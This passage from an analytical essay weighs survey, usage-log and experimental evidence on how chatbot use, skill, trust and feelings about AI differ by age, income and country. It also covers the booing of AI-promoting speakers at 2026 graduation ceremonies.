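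Gallup also found that schoolchildren whose parents often use AI are much more likely to use it daily or weekly themselves, and that children of non-users often use it rarely or never. Children's use thus tends to resemble their parents', unlike in Tapscott's "generation lap", where children overtake their parents. The survey can't show who influences whom. Parents may introduce their children to chatbots, children may introduce their parents, or both may live in households that buy new technology early. In each case, a child's year of birth is a poor guide to how much AI the child uses.

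Teenagers use chatbots about as much as people in their twenties do. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, in September and October 2025. Among the teenagers, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only 51% of the parents said their child used chatbots, and 28% were unsure.

Much of teenagers' chatbot use is for schoolwork. In total, 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, although only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. They used chatbots to research topics (48%), solve mathematics problems (43%) and edit their own writing (35%). In Gallup's survey, 56% of those still at school used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of those who had left. So young people's heavy use may be partly an age effect that comes from being a student. Whether students who rely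 on chatbots for essays will rely on them at work depends partly on the job.

### What people of different ages use chatbots for

Pew asked people what they use chatbots for, and the answers partly test Altman's claim that people use ChatGPT as a search engine, a life adviser or an operating system depending on their age. In the table below, the first number is the percentage of the whole age group that uses chatbots for each purpose. The number in brackets is the approximate percentage of the group's chatbot users who do so, calculated by dividing the first number by the group's 2026 figure above. The figures for work cover only people with jobs.

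| Purpose | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54 (82) | 53 (87) | 37 (88) | 20 (87) |
| Tasks at work | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Medical advice | 27 (41) | 25 (41) | 17 (40) | 11 (48) |
| Emotional support or advice | 20 (30) | 13 (21) | 4 (10) | 2 (9) |
| News | 15 (23) | 17 (28) | 13 (31) | 8 (35) |

Searching for information was the most common use of chatbots at every age. Young people look different in the unbracketed figures, which include non-users, mainly because more of them use chatbots. Among users, seeking medical advice was about equally common at all ages, and getting news was, if anything, more common among older people.

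Emotional support is the exception, with about 30% of chatbot users under 30 turning to chatbots for it, roughly three times the share among users over 50. The 30-to-49 group falls in between, as Altman suggested. His phrase "life adviser" fairly describes the younger users who seek this support, but four in five Americans under 30 don't use a chatbot this way.

Teenagers are less likely than people in their twenties to seek such advice. McClain and colleagues found that 12% had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with Pew's 20% for adults under 30, even though the question to teenagers counted anyone who had tried it once. Some teenagers may not have admitted it, since only 18% of parents were comfortable with the idea. If the difference is real, it is evidence against the theory that each younger cohort relies more on AI. People in their twenties may have more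 break-ups, moves and job changes to ask about.

The operating-system comparison is harder to test, because Pew didn't ask whether people connect chatbots to their files or keep complicated prompts ready. Its youngest age group also mixes students with people who left education years ago. But 69% of Americans under 30 do not use a chatbot every day, so most young adults cannot be consulting ChatGPT about nearly every decision, though Altman may have described some students accurately.

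### What OpenAI's records add

Surveys depend on people remembering and admitting what they do, but companies that run chatbots can examine the messages themselves. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic without reading private messages. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025 and that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work.

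Users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the ChatGPT messages from adults who had told OpenAI their age, according to a study described in an economist's blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). This share would be inflated if younger users were more willing to give their age, a possibility raised in the post. Only about 23% of the 18-to-25 group's messages concerned work, and the share of messages about work rose with age until retirement. Among users aged 66 and over it was 16%, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

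OpenAI has since published updated figures under the name Signals. The marketing firm Thrive Agency (2026) compiled them to show each age group's share of messages worldwide by month.

| Age | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 36.1 | 30.3 |
| 25–34 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| 35–44 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| 45–54 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 55–64 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 65 and over | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The share of ChatGPT messages sent by people aged 35 and over rose from 27% to 34% in eleven months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that every age group was sending more messages, so younger people's share fell only because older people's use grew faster. The share from users aged 18 to 24 also followed the school calendar in 2025, falling from April to August and then rising by about 2 points by November. Messages about schoolwork dropped in summer too.

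The same records offer some support for Altman's picture. In March 2026, users aged 18 to 24 sent 32.5% of the messages asking for practical guidance, a category broad enough to include tutoring, and 28.9% of those seeking information. Users aged 35 to 44 sent 17.4% and 18.9%. Relative to the number of information-seeking messages they sent, the younger group made about a fifth more requests for guidance than the older one. That difference is much smaller than "unbelievable" suggests, and homework could account for some of it.

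Experience with the software also changes how people use it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of adults who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after joining, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI did not split these results by age, but they suggest that some of younger users' apparent versatility comes from having started earlier. If so, people who begin at 45 may develop it too.

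Surveys are better for counting how many people use AI for a given purpose, while records are better for measuring how often they do, so the two can give very different impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT ten questions a day and, once a month, asks it about a quarrel with a friend. In a survey, the student counts as someone who gets personal advice from a chatbot, but in the records the quarrel is one message in 300. This is why 20% of young adults can report seeking emotional support while, as Gizmodo noted in its report on the OpenAI study, few messages are personal or emotional.

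The records also leave out many people. OpenAI (2026) excludes users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their messages used to train models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it omits, for example, an accountant who uses ChatGPT through an employer's account. This probably understates use by middle-aged professionals, and it hides some use by students whose universities provide accounts. If young people move to a competitor's chatbot, OpenAI's records will show a decline even if their overall use of AI has not fallen.

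### Unequal use among the young

Chatbot use among American adults varies with income as well as age. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. That 25-point gap is about as wide as the one between people under 30 and people aged 50 to 64. For a household of three, Pew defines upper income as above roughly $156,000 a year and lower income as below roughly $52,000.

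Parents in households earning $75,000 or more were more likely than poorer parents to say their teenager used chatbots. But 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. These teenagers may be using a chatbot in place of a tutor their family cannot afford, or they may be using it to do work they would have learned from. Heavy use is compatible with either, which is one reason the second premise also requires measured skill.

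Gallup found that pupils from lower-income households were more likely than others to say their school provided AI tools and allowed them for schoolwork, but least likely to say it had rules about AI. Overall, only 28% of pupils said their school provided AI tools.

Young Americans' use of AI also varies by race. In Gallup's survey, about 60% of Asian and 57% of Black respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 52% of Hispanic and 47% of white respondents. About 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 8% of white teenagers. How often young Americans use AI varies less by sex. Teenage boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates, and Gallup's 4-point gap between young men and women is small enough to be sampling error.

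### Outside the United States

The strong claim is about a global generation, but comparable figures on AI use by age are scarce outside rich countries. Pew has measured awareness of AI, which sets a rough upper limit on deliberate use. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI. The share was usually much higher among adults under 35 than among those aged 50 and over. In Japan, it was 77% for the younger group and 39% for the older.

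Awareness of AI differs as much between countries as between age groups. In Japan, 53% of all adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya. Kenya and India were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half had heard even a little. People with more education knew more about AI in most of the countries, and men knew more than women in about half of them.

Young people send most of India's ChatGPT messages, even though most young Indians may not use it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage*, reported OpenAI figures showing that Indians aged 18 to 24 sent nearly half of the country's messages and people under 30 sent 80%. Worldwide, the 18-to-24 group sent about 31% that month. India's young population explains some of the difference. The percentages cover only people who already use ChatGPT, so they don't show what proportion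 of young Indians use it. Most adults in India had heard nothing about AI or could not say that they had.

Older people are catching up with the young in other countries too, as Pew found in the United States. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) compared 111 countries and found that people aged 35 and over had increased their share of messages in nearly all of them over the previous year, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Singapore was among the few exceptions. The figures come only from users who state their age.

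Poorer countries are also gaining on richer ones, from a very low base. OpenAI reports that the number of ChatGPT users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and the countries with the lowest levels of human development. In early 2026, Haiti and Tanzania were among the countries rising fastest in the ranking by messages per person, but they had reached only 82nd and 96th place. Even where growth is high, most young people in such places may never have used a chatbot.

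In some of these countries, most ChatGPT users are men. OpenAI doesn't record users' sex, so it guesses from first names. By that measure, women now account for more than half of use worldwide, but the male majority is largest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI doesn't publish this comparison by age, but people under 35 send about two-thirds of ChatGPT messages worldwide, so the imbalance in those five countries probably exists among young people too. If so, a cross-border movement that organised through chatbots would hear from far fewer young women than young men there.

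## Whether growing up with a technology makes people skilled at it

Americans under 50 use chatbots much more than older people do, but the second premise also requires people who grow up with AI to be better at using it. It is easy to confuse exposure (how long or how often someone has used a technology), confidence (how good they think they are at it) and ability (how well they do when tested on it). Prensky's comparison with native speakers assumes that exposure produces ability.

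### The record on digital natives

Seven years after Prensky's essays, *The 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett, Maton and Kervin, 2008) compared the claims with existing research and found little evidence for them. In a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, nearly all used email and word processors, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. In an Australian study, 21% of university students kept a blog. Bennett and colleagues also doubted that everyday skills carry over to harder tasks. A child who can look up cheats for a computer game may be unable to tell whether a website is relevant to a school project. Researchers who watched middle-school pupils search the web had seen them make "hasty, random choices with little thought and evaluation".

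The review suggested that people may vary as much within the digital-native generation as between generations. That undermines the stereotype, but young people could vary widely and still be more skilled on average than older people. Most of the studies it cited covered only young people, so they could not compare the generations.

In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai (2002) gave search tasks to a random sample of internet users in a suburban American county and recorded whether they found what they were looking for and how long they took. Older people did worse, and people with more experience of the technology did better. This is evidence for the digital-native side because the study measured ability. However, it used a single round of tests, so the difference between older and younger people may be due only to their age, not their generation.

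Hargittai later surveyed 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, nearly all of whom had grown up with computers. In *Digital Na(t)ives?* (2010), she reported that their understanding of internet terms still varied widely, and that students with better-educated parents understood more. *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, by Hargittai, Piper and Morris, also found considerable variation in know-how among older American adults.

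By 2017 some education researchers were calling the digital native a myth. Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017) argued that growing up with digital media does not by itself make people skilled with information, and that digital natives' supposed talent for multitasking does not exist. Eynon argued in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that belief in digital natives harms children, because adults who assume children already understand technology give them less help with it.

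### What pupils can do on a computer

The largest test of whether exposure produces skill is the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS). *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected data from 132,998 pupils in 5,299 schools across 34 countries. Most were about 14 and in their eighth year of school. Each pupil completed two half-hour modules on a computer. Each module began with short tasks, most taking less than a minute, and ended with a 10-to-15-minute task, such as making a presentation about breathing or an itinerary for a school trip from sources provided.

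On average, 24% of pupils fell below the lowest of the four levels and could carry out only the simplest commands under explicit instruction. Another 27% reached Level 1 and could do basic information tasks if told how. So about half could not work independently or make basic judgements about whether online information was credible. Only 1% reached the top level, where pupils evaluate sources and control how they search and present information. Three-quarters of pupils used digital devices every day outside school for things other than schoolwork.

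Pupils who had used digital devices for at least five years did score higher, averaging 492 compared with 465 for those with less experience. The 27-point gap is a little under a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen pupil from the more experienced group would outscore one from the other group about 58% of the time. Even that probably overstates the effect of experience, because the comparison doesn't adjust for family background, and richer families may buy devices earlier. The gap was 58 points in Azerbaijan but only 3 in Slovenia, too small to distinguish from chance.

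Exposure seems to matter even less when countries are compared. In Norway, 73% of pupils had at least five years' experience, and these pupils averaged 513. Only 40% of South Korean pupils had that much experience, but those with less averaged 532, even though the Norwegians were a school year ahead. What the Korean pupils learned evidently mattered more than the extra years of experience.

Confidence was also a poor guide to ability. Across ten tasks, including judging whether to trust information on the internet, an average of about 83% of pupils said they could do each one very or moderately well. Within countries, the correlation between confidence and test scores averaged 0.24, which means differences in confidence accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Between countries, higher confidence was weakly associated with lower scores. South Korean pupils, for example, had the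 highest scores and some of the lowest confidence.

ICILS has also tested pupils of about the same age at different dates. *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* (2024), published by IEA, which runs the study, reports that no country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved. The pupils of 2023 were small children when smartphones and tablets spread, so they should have outscored those of 2013 if growing up with technology produced these skills. In the United States, the average fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023, according to NCES's *U.S. Eighth-Graders’ Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024), and a quarter of pupils did not reach Level 1. Peggy Carr, then head of the federal agency that published the U.S. results, said they raised questions about the technological savvy of "digital natives".

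School closures during the pandemic may explain part of the decline. Also, too few of the sampled American schools and pupils took part in 2023 to meet the study's standards. But a decade of more technology at home did not raise scores anywhere researchers could check.

ICILS includes no adults, so it cannot show whether 14-year-olds are more or less skilled than their parents. It also provides little direct evidence about chatbots, because its organisers sent the final tests to participating countries in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

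### Confidence and ability with AI

In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 31% of American adults under 30 said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. These percentages include people who don't use chatbots, whom the last column below leaves out.

| Age | Very or extremely confident, all adults (%) | Very or extremely confident, chatbot users (%, approximate) |
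|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 47 |
| 30–49 | 23 | 38 |
| 50–64 | 12 | 29 |
| 65 and over | 6 | 26 |

In the headline figures, the youngest people are five times as likely as the oldest to be confident, but among users they are less than twice as likely. Much of the headline gap is due to a difference in use between the age groups.

Researchers need tests with right and wrong answers to find out whether confident people are also skilled, and until recently there were few such tests. *Measuring AI Literacy* (Hargis) summarizes a 2024 review of 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 asked people to rate themselves and only 3 tested performance. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of scale and found that they do not agree well. A survey that asks people how well they understand AI may therefore rank age groups by confidence rather than skill.

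The most relevant performance test comes from Germany. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents the test, which about 500 adults took. The correlation between age and score was 0.01, practically zero. In a sample this size, sampling error alone is unlikely to hide a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 in either direction. Education made far more difference. People with a degree averaged 31.0 points and people without one averaged 26.9, a gap of just over half a standard deviation.

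This result counts against the second premise, but it has limits. A simple correlation can miss a curved relationship, such as one where people in their forties do best and both younger and older people do worse. A test of knowledge may also miss practical skill, and *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) gives a reason to suspect this. It reports that trainees in a robotics programme who took a course on using AI improved markedly on quizzes about what they had just learned, but their scores on two general AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. The groups were very small (the first had 13 trainees), so the tests might have missed a modest improvement. Still, if training barely changes scores on a test, years of practice may not change them either.

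Much larger tests exist, but only for students. Mehou, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave a generative AI literacy test to new students at two US universities, 3,037 at James Madison University and 3,709 at Auburn University. *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (2026) compares first-year engineering students' actual and perceived knowledge of AI, according to how much they have used it. Such studies can show how much young people differ from one another, but without older participants they can't show whether the young have an advantage.

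None of these studies directly tests AI fluency by age. A direct test would involve giving a representative sample of teenagers, young adults and older people the same chatbot and the same problem, then marking their work, including whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes. The test would need regular revision, since a prompt-writing trick that helped in 2023 may be useless with the models of 2026.

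### Who is better at spotting falsehoods

Judging whether information is true is part of AI fluency, and researchers have compared age groups on this skill for longer than on AI fluency as a whole. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers measured different things.

Older people seem to share more fake news than younger people. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) linked survey answers to what Americans had posted on Facebook around the 2016 election. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake-news sites as the youngest group did. Most people in every age group shared none, including about nine in ten of those over 65.

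Older people seem to be better than younger people at judging headlines. The *Misinformation Susceptibility Test* (Maertens and colleagues, 2023) asks people to sort 20 headlines into real and fake. When the polling company YouGov gave it to 1,516 American adults in April 2023, 36% of those aged 65 and over got more than 16 right, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 29. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan and colleagues, 2024), a pooled analysis of 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants, also found that older people were better at telling true news from false.

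Both results can be correct. Someone may recognise a false story when asked to judge it, yet share it in a hurry because it makes their party look good or will amuse a friend. Long experience of politics also helps people recognise implausible headlines, regardless of their skill with computers, and today's young adults may gain that advantage as they age. The Facebook figures may partly reflect what appeared in older users' feeds in 2016, when young people were already sharing elsewhere.

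A third kind of test measures how well people recognise AI-made material. In the *AI Content Detection Study* by The CareSide, an Australian care company, adults aged 18 to 29 and 30 to 44 did about equally well, and older groups did significantly worse. The published statistics imply about 3,200 participants, with age group accounting for roughly 14% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence because it comes from a company's marketing study, but the pattern resembles the one for chatbot use, where people in their thirties and early forties also matched those in their twenties. If familiarity with AI-made images or text helps people detect them, people may acquire that familiarity in adulthood, and it may go out of date quickly because each new model makes different mistakes.

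The strong claim holds only if digital natives can weigh evidence in a public decision. The headline tests come closest to measuring that skill, and older people do better on them.

### Whether heavy use weakens skills

Growing up with AI might even make people less skilled, if they let it do work they would otherwise learn from. Surveys tend to support this worry. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found a correlation of −0.68 between AI tool use and critical thinking. The youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, depended on AI most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores.

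That correlation is very strong, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. People who dislike effortful thinking may choose to use AI more, and 20-year-olds may have scored lower than 50-year-olds even before chatbots existed. Much of the data on people's habits was also self-reported, so it may be inaccurate.

Randomised experiments deal with the first problem, because chance decides who gets the AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. One group used its notes and textbook, a second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, the second group scored 48% higher than the first, and the third group 127% higher. In a later exam without AI,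 the second group scored 17% lower than the first. The hint-giving version removed almost all of that harm, but the third group still did no better in the exam than the first.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done. If young people generally make the same mistake, heavy use could raise confidence while lowering ability, and Pew's confidence figures would be a misleading measure of skill.

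Using AI can reduce how much adults learn, too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

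These experiments show that people can learn less about a subject when AI does the exercises for them. They lasted from about an hour to a few sessions and tested only the material practised, so they do not show a general or lasting decline in reasoning. No experiment has followed children who used chatbots from age six into adulthood. The harm depended on how the software behaved and perhaps on how people used it, so teaching might make a difference.

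### Whether schools can turn exposure into skill

A defender of the second premise can accept all this and reply that exposure still makes the skill easier to learn. Children who already use AI every day may need only a little good teaching to become fluent, while an adult who has never used a chatbot would need much more.

Trials give some support to the idea that digital skills can be taught. *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) describes six 50-minute lessons in American high-school government classes. Pupils learned to check an unfamiliar website as professional fact-checkers do, by leaving it quickly and looking up what other sources say about it. Across 499 pupils, those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging credibility than those in similar classes who did not. The researchers matched the classes rather than assigning them randomly,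 so the classes may have differed in other ways.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria of a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test covering English, knowledge of AI and digital skills, and 0.23 higher on English alone. The comparison group received no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the additional teaching.

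The reply also requires that earlier exposure make teaching more effective, and neither trial shows this. The Nigerian result suggests that pupils can gain a good deal from a short course even in a country where chatbots are less common. Older people may benefit as well. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a small group of older adults raised their AI literacy scores by an average of 0.55 points after a short course. The participant who started lowest, at 1.64, gained 2.18 points, while one of the highest scorers fell by 0.36. The study had no comparison group, and people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second attempt anyway, so the true gain may be smaller.

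If teaching produces skill, whether people were taught will matter more than when they were born. Pupils in ICILS were more likely to say they had learned how to search for and evaluate online information outside school than in it. NCES found that 73% of American eighth-graders had learned to identify scam messages outside school, compared with 53% across all the participating countries and regions. Children whose parents can teach them these skills will have an advantage. In every round of ICILS so far, pupils from better-off homes have tended to score higher.

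## What younger people feel about AI and how far they trust it

The third premise of the strong claim requires trust as well as skill, because a cohort could be highly skilled with AI and still refuse to let it influence decisions that bind other people. Across 47 countries, people under 35 trust AI more than people over 55 do, but only about half of the younger group trust it. Young Americans' views of AI have recently worsened more sharply than those of older Americans, though young Americans use it about as much as before.

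### Trust, reliance and approval

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the University of Melbourne, is the largest study to compare trust in AI by age. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by acting on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well and safely. Reliance requires only acting on the output. Approval, which the study calls acceptance, means thinking that others should use AI for a given purpose.

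A person can rely on AI, trust it or approve of it without doing the other two. A student may hand in a chatbot's summary of a book while suspecting that parts of it are wrong. A translator may trust the software's French completely but object to it because it is taking her work. Someone else may be glad that hospitals use AI to read scans but unwilling to give it their own medical history.

Gillespie and colleagues found that 72% of people accepted the use of AI systems at least moderately, while 46% were willing to trust them, so at least 26% must have accepted AI without being willing to trust it. Among students, 53% trusted AI tools in their studies, but 76% of those who used AI had at some time relied on its output without evaluating it, so some must have relied on tools they didn't trust.

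Collective decisions that use AI require trust as well as reliance. A council's clerks might rely on a chatbot to summarise ten thousand public comments because they have no time to read them all, but residents who distrusted AI would have little reason to accept the result.

### Trust by age in 47 countries

The Melbourne team surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the research, which the university team conducted independently. The table gives percentages of each age group. "High acceptance" means approving of AI highly or completely, and "regular use" means using it at least every few months.

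| Age | Willing to trust AI | High acceptance | Regular use | Any AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 51 | 42 | 84 | 56 |
| 35–54 | 48 | 35 | 69 | 41 |
| 55 and over | 38 | 24 | 44 | 20 |

Trust varies less with age than use does. The youngest group was 40 points more likely than the oldest to use AI regularly, but only 13 points more likely to trust it. People aged 35 to 54 trusted AI almost as much as those under 35, so most of the gap in trust is between people over 55 and everyone else.

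Training could explain part of the age gap in trust. Among people with some AI training or education, 60% trusted AI, compared with 37% of those without. If those rates held at every age, about 50% of the youngest group and 42% of the oldest would trust AI, because more young people have had training. That difference would account for 8 of the 13 points. The estimate is probably too high, since trained people also tend to be younger and richer, and people who already like AI may be more likely to take a course in it. Any part of the gap that does come from training could close if more older people took courses.

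Trust in AI varies much more with income and country than with age. Among people with high incomes, 69% trusted AI, compared with 32% of those with low incomes. In Nigeria 79% trusted it, compared with 25% to 28% in Finland and Japan. Trust averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. A 60-year-old in Lagos may well trust AI more than a 20-year-old in Helsinki, which counts against the idea of a single global generation with its own attitude to the technology.

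Trust also fell between 2022 and 2024. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both years, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems dropped from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about them rose from 49% to 62%. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. The researchers suggest that people learned AI's limits as they used it more. They surveyed different people each year, so they can't tell whose views changed.

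A generation that trusts AI more would not necessarily make better decisions with it. Among employees under 35, 65% reported using AI carelessly or inappropriately, such as by accepting output without checking it or hiding that they had used it, compared with half or fewer of older employees. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI, though age accounted for only about 4% of the variation. In a separate model, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to scrutinise its output. Some of what looks like trust among young workers may therefore be a habit of not checking, which would be a serious fault in someone using AI to draft a law or settle a dispute.

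Trust also depends on what the AI is for. The researchers randomly assigned each person questions about one of four applications. People trusted healthcare AI most (52%) and AI that helps managers hire and promote people least (42%). The hiring and promotion use is more relevant to the third premise, because it affects people who didn't choose to consult the AI. When asked how managers should make such decisions, 45% of employees preferred to give humans three-quarters of the say and AI one-quarter, and 29% preferred equal shares. About one in eight wanted AI to have most or all of the say.

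### A year of falling enthusiasm in the United States

Gallup's surveys of Americans aged 14 to 29 measure feelings about AI in more detail. The table shows the percentage who agreed that AI makes them feel each emotion. Gallup did not report an earlier figure for curiosity.

| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | – | 49 | 69 | 28 |
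| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Anxious | about the same | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |

With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a change of about 5 points from one year to the next. The falls in excitement and hope and the rise in anger are all well above that, and too large to be explained by the people who entered the age group that year.

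Young people who used AI every day were far more positive about it than those who never did, but their excitement also fell by 18 points and their hope by 11, while their anger and anxiety hardly changed. Gallup also found that the share of young people who agreed that AI helps people finish work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who agreed that it speeds up learning fell from 53% to 46%.

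Young workers seem especially doubtful. Among employed members of Gen Z, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 15% thought the opposite. When Gallup asked which work they would trust more, 69% chose work done by a person without AI, 28% chose work done by a person with its help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone.

The trust question forces a choice, so someone who trusts both kinds of work highly but slightly prefers the human version gives the same answer as someone who thinks AI ruins everything. Many of the 69% may use AI themselves and still want their colleagues to do without it. Because Gallup surveyed only young people, its figures cannot show whether older workers are more trusting.

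In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. The table below shows the percentage of each age group who expected a negative effect, followed in brackets by the approximate percentage after leaving out people who said they were unsure.

| Age | Negative for society | Negative for them personally |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48 (52) | 37 (42) |
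| 30–49 | 39 (44) | 30 (36) |
| 50–64 | 38 (43) | 28 (35) |
| 65 and over | 35 (44) | 28 (39) |

Adults under 30 were the most likely of any age group to expect AI to harm society, and only 14% of them expected it to do good. Among people who had a view, those under 30 were more pessimistic than everyone else, and the older groups were about equally pessimistic. Pessimism appears to decline steadily with age when the unsure are included, but 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 8% of the youngest group. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, the youngest and oldest groups hardly differed once the unsure were left out. Between 61% and 65% of each age group said that AI was advancing too quickly.

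Younger chatbot users were also more likely to think that using chatbots hurt their creativity. About 30% of users under 30 thought so, compared with about 17% of those aged 50 to 64. Because they were judging their own experience, their answers are harder to dismiss as a reaction to the news.

### Younger people in other countries

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that in most of the 25 countries surveyed, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Greece, 59% of the older group felt more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of the younger group. The gap was unusually small in the United States, and by June 2026 it had nearly closed.

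Young people who are less concerned about AI are not necessarily enthusiastic about it. Across the 25 countries, a median of 42% of adults were equally concerned and excited, 34% were mainly concerned and only 16% were mainly excited. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country. A young Greek who was not mainly concerned may therefore have had mixed feelings. Older adults in many of these countries were also less likely to answer the question, so the figures represent them less well than they represent young people.

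Mixed feelings show up more clearly when people can report hope and fear separately. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people under 35 were both the most nervous age group (52%) and the most excited (56%). These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of them must have been both. In commentary elsewhere, Ipsos describes the young as less excited than their elders, so the excitement figure is less reliable than the nervousness figure. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar overlap among adults of all ages, 68% of whom were at least moderately optimistic about AI and 61% at least moderately worried.

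These surveys can seem to contradict each other because they count ambivalent people differently. Pew's question lets someone with strong hopes and strong fears answer "equally", and neither headline figure includes that person. In a survey with separate questions, the same person counts as both nervous and excited. If young people have both stronger hopes and stronger fears than their elders, one pollster can find them less concerned while another finds them more nervous.

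### The booing at graduation ceremonies

In May 2026, graduates at several American universities booed speakers who talked about AI. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was jeered repeatedly as he told about 10,000 University of Arizona graduates that AI would touch every profession and every relationship. Graduates at Middle Tennessee State University booed a record-company executive who told them to "deal with it". At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students had petitioned for a different speaker before an AI promoter from the software company Adobe gave the speech.

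The booing made young people's anger visible, but it is poor evidence of how common that anger is. A crowd can sound unanimous when many of its members are silent, and reporters don't cover the ceremonies where a speaker mentions AI and nobody objects. At the University of Central Florida, a property executive called AI "the next industrial revolution" in front of graduates in the arts, humanities and communication, according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Many of those graduates had trained to make the kinds of writing and pictures that generative AI produces, so engineering graduates might have reacted differently.

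Some of the booing had other causes. At Arizona, part of the audience shouted about Schmidt's name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not itself imply wrongdoing. At Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, an automated reader got graduates' names wrong and skipped others, which gave people reason to be annoyed whatever they thought of AI in general. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reports that the audience booed when the college's president explained that the reader was a new AI system.

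The reasons graduates gave afterwards are more useful. Olivia Malone, who was leaving Arizona for law school, complained that the university discouraged students from using AI and penalised them for it, then invited an advocate of AI to address them. Sami Wargo had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the advertisements asked applicants to "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes at Marquette had banned her from using it. Students can consistently resent a technology that their teachers forbid and their future employers require, although Rogelberg (2026) observed that college students' attitudes to AI can seem paradoxical.

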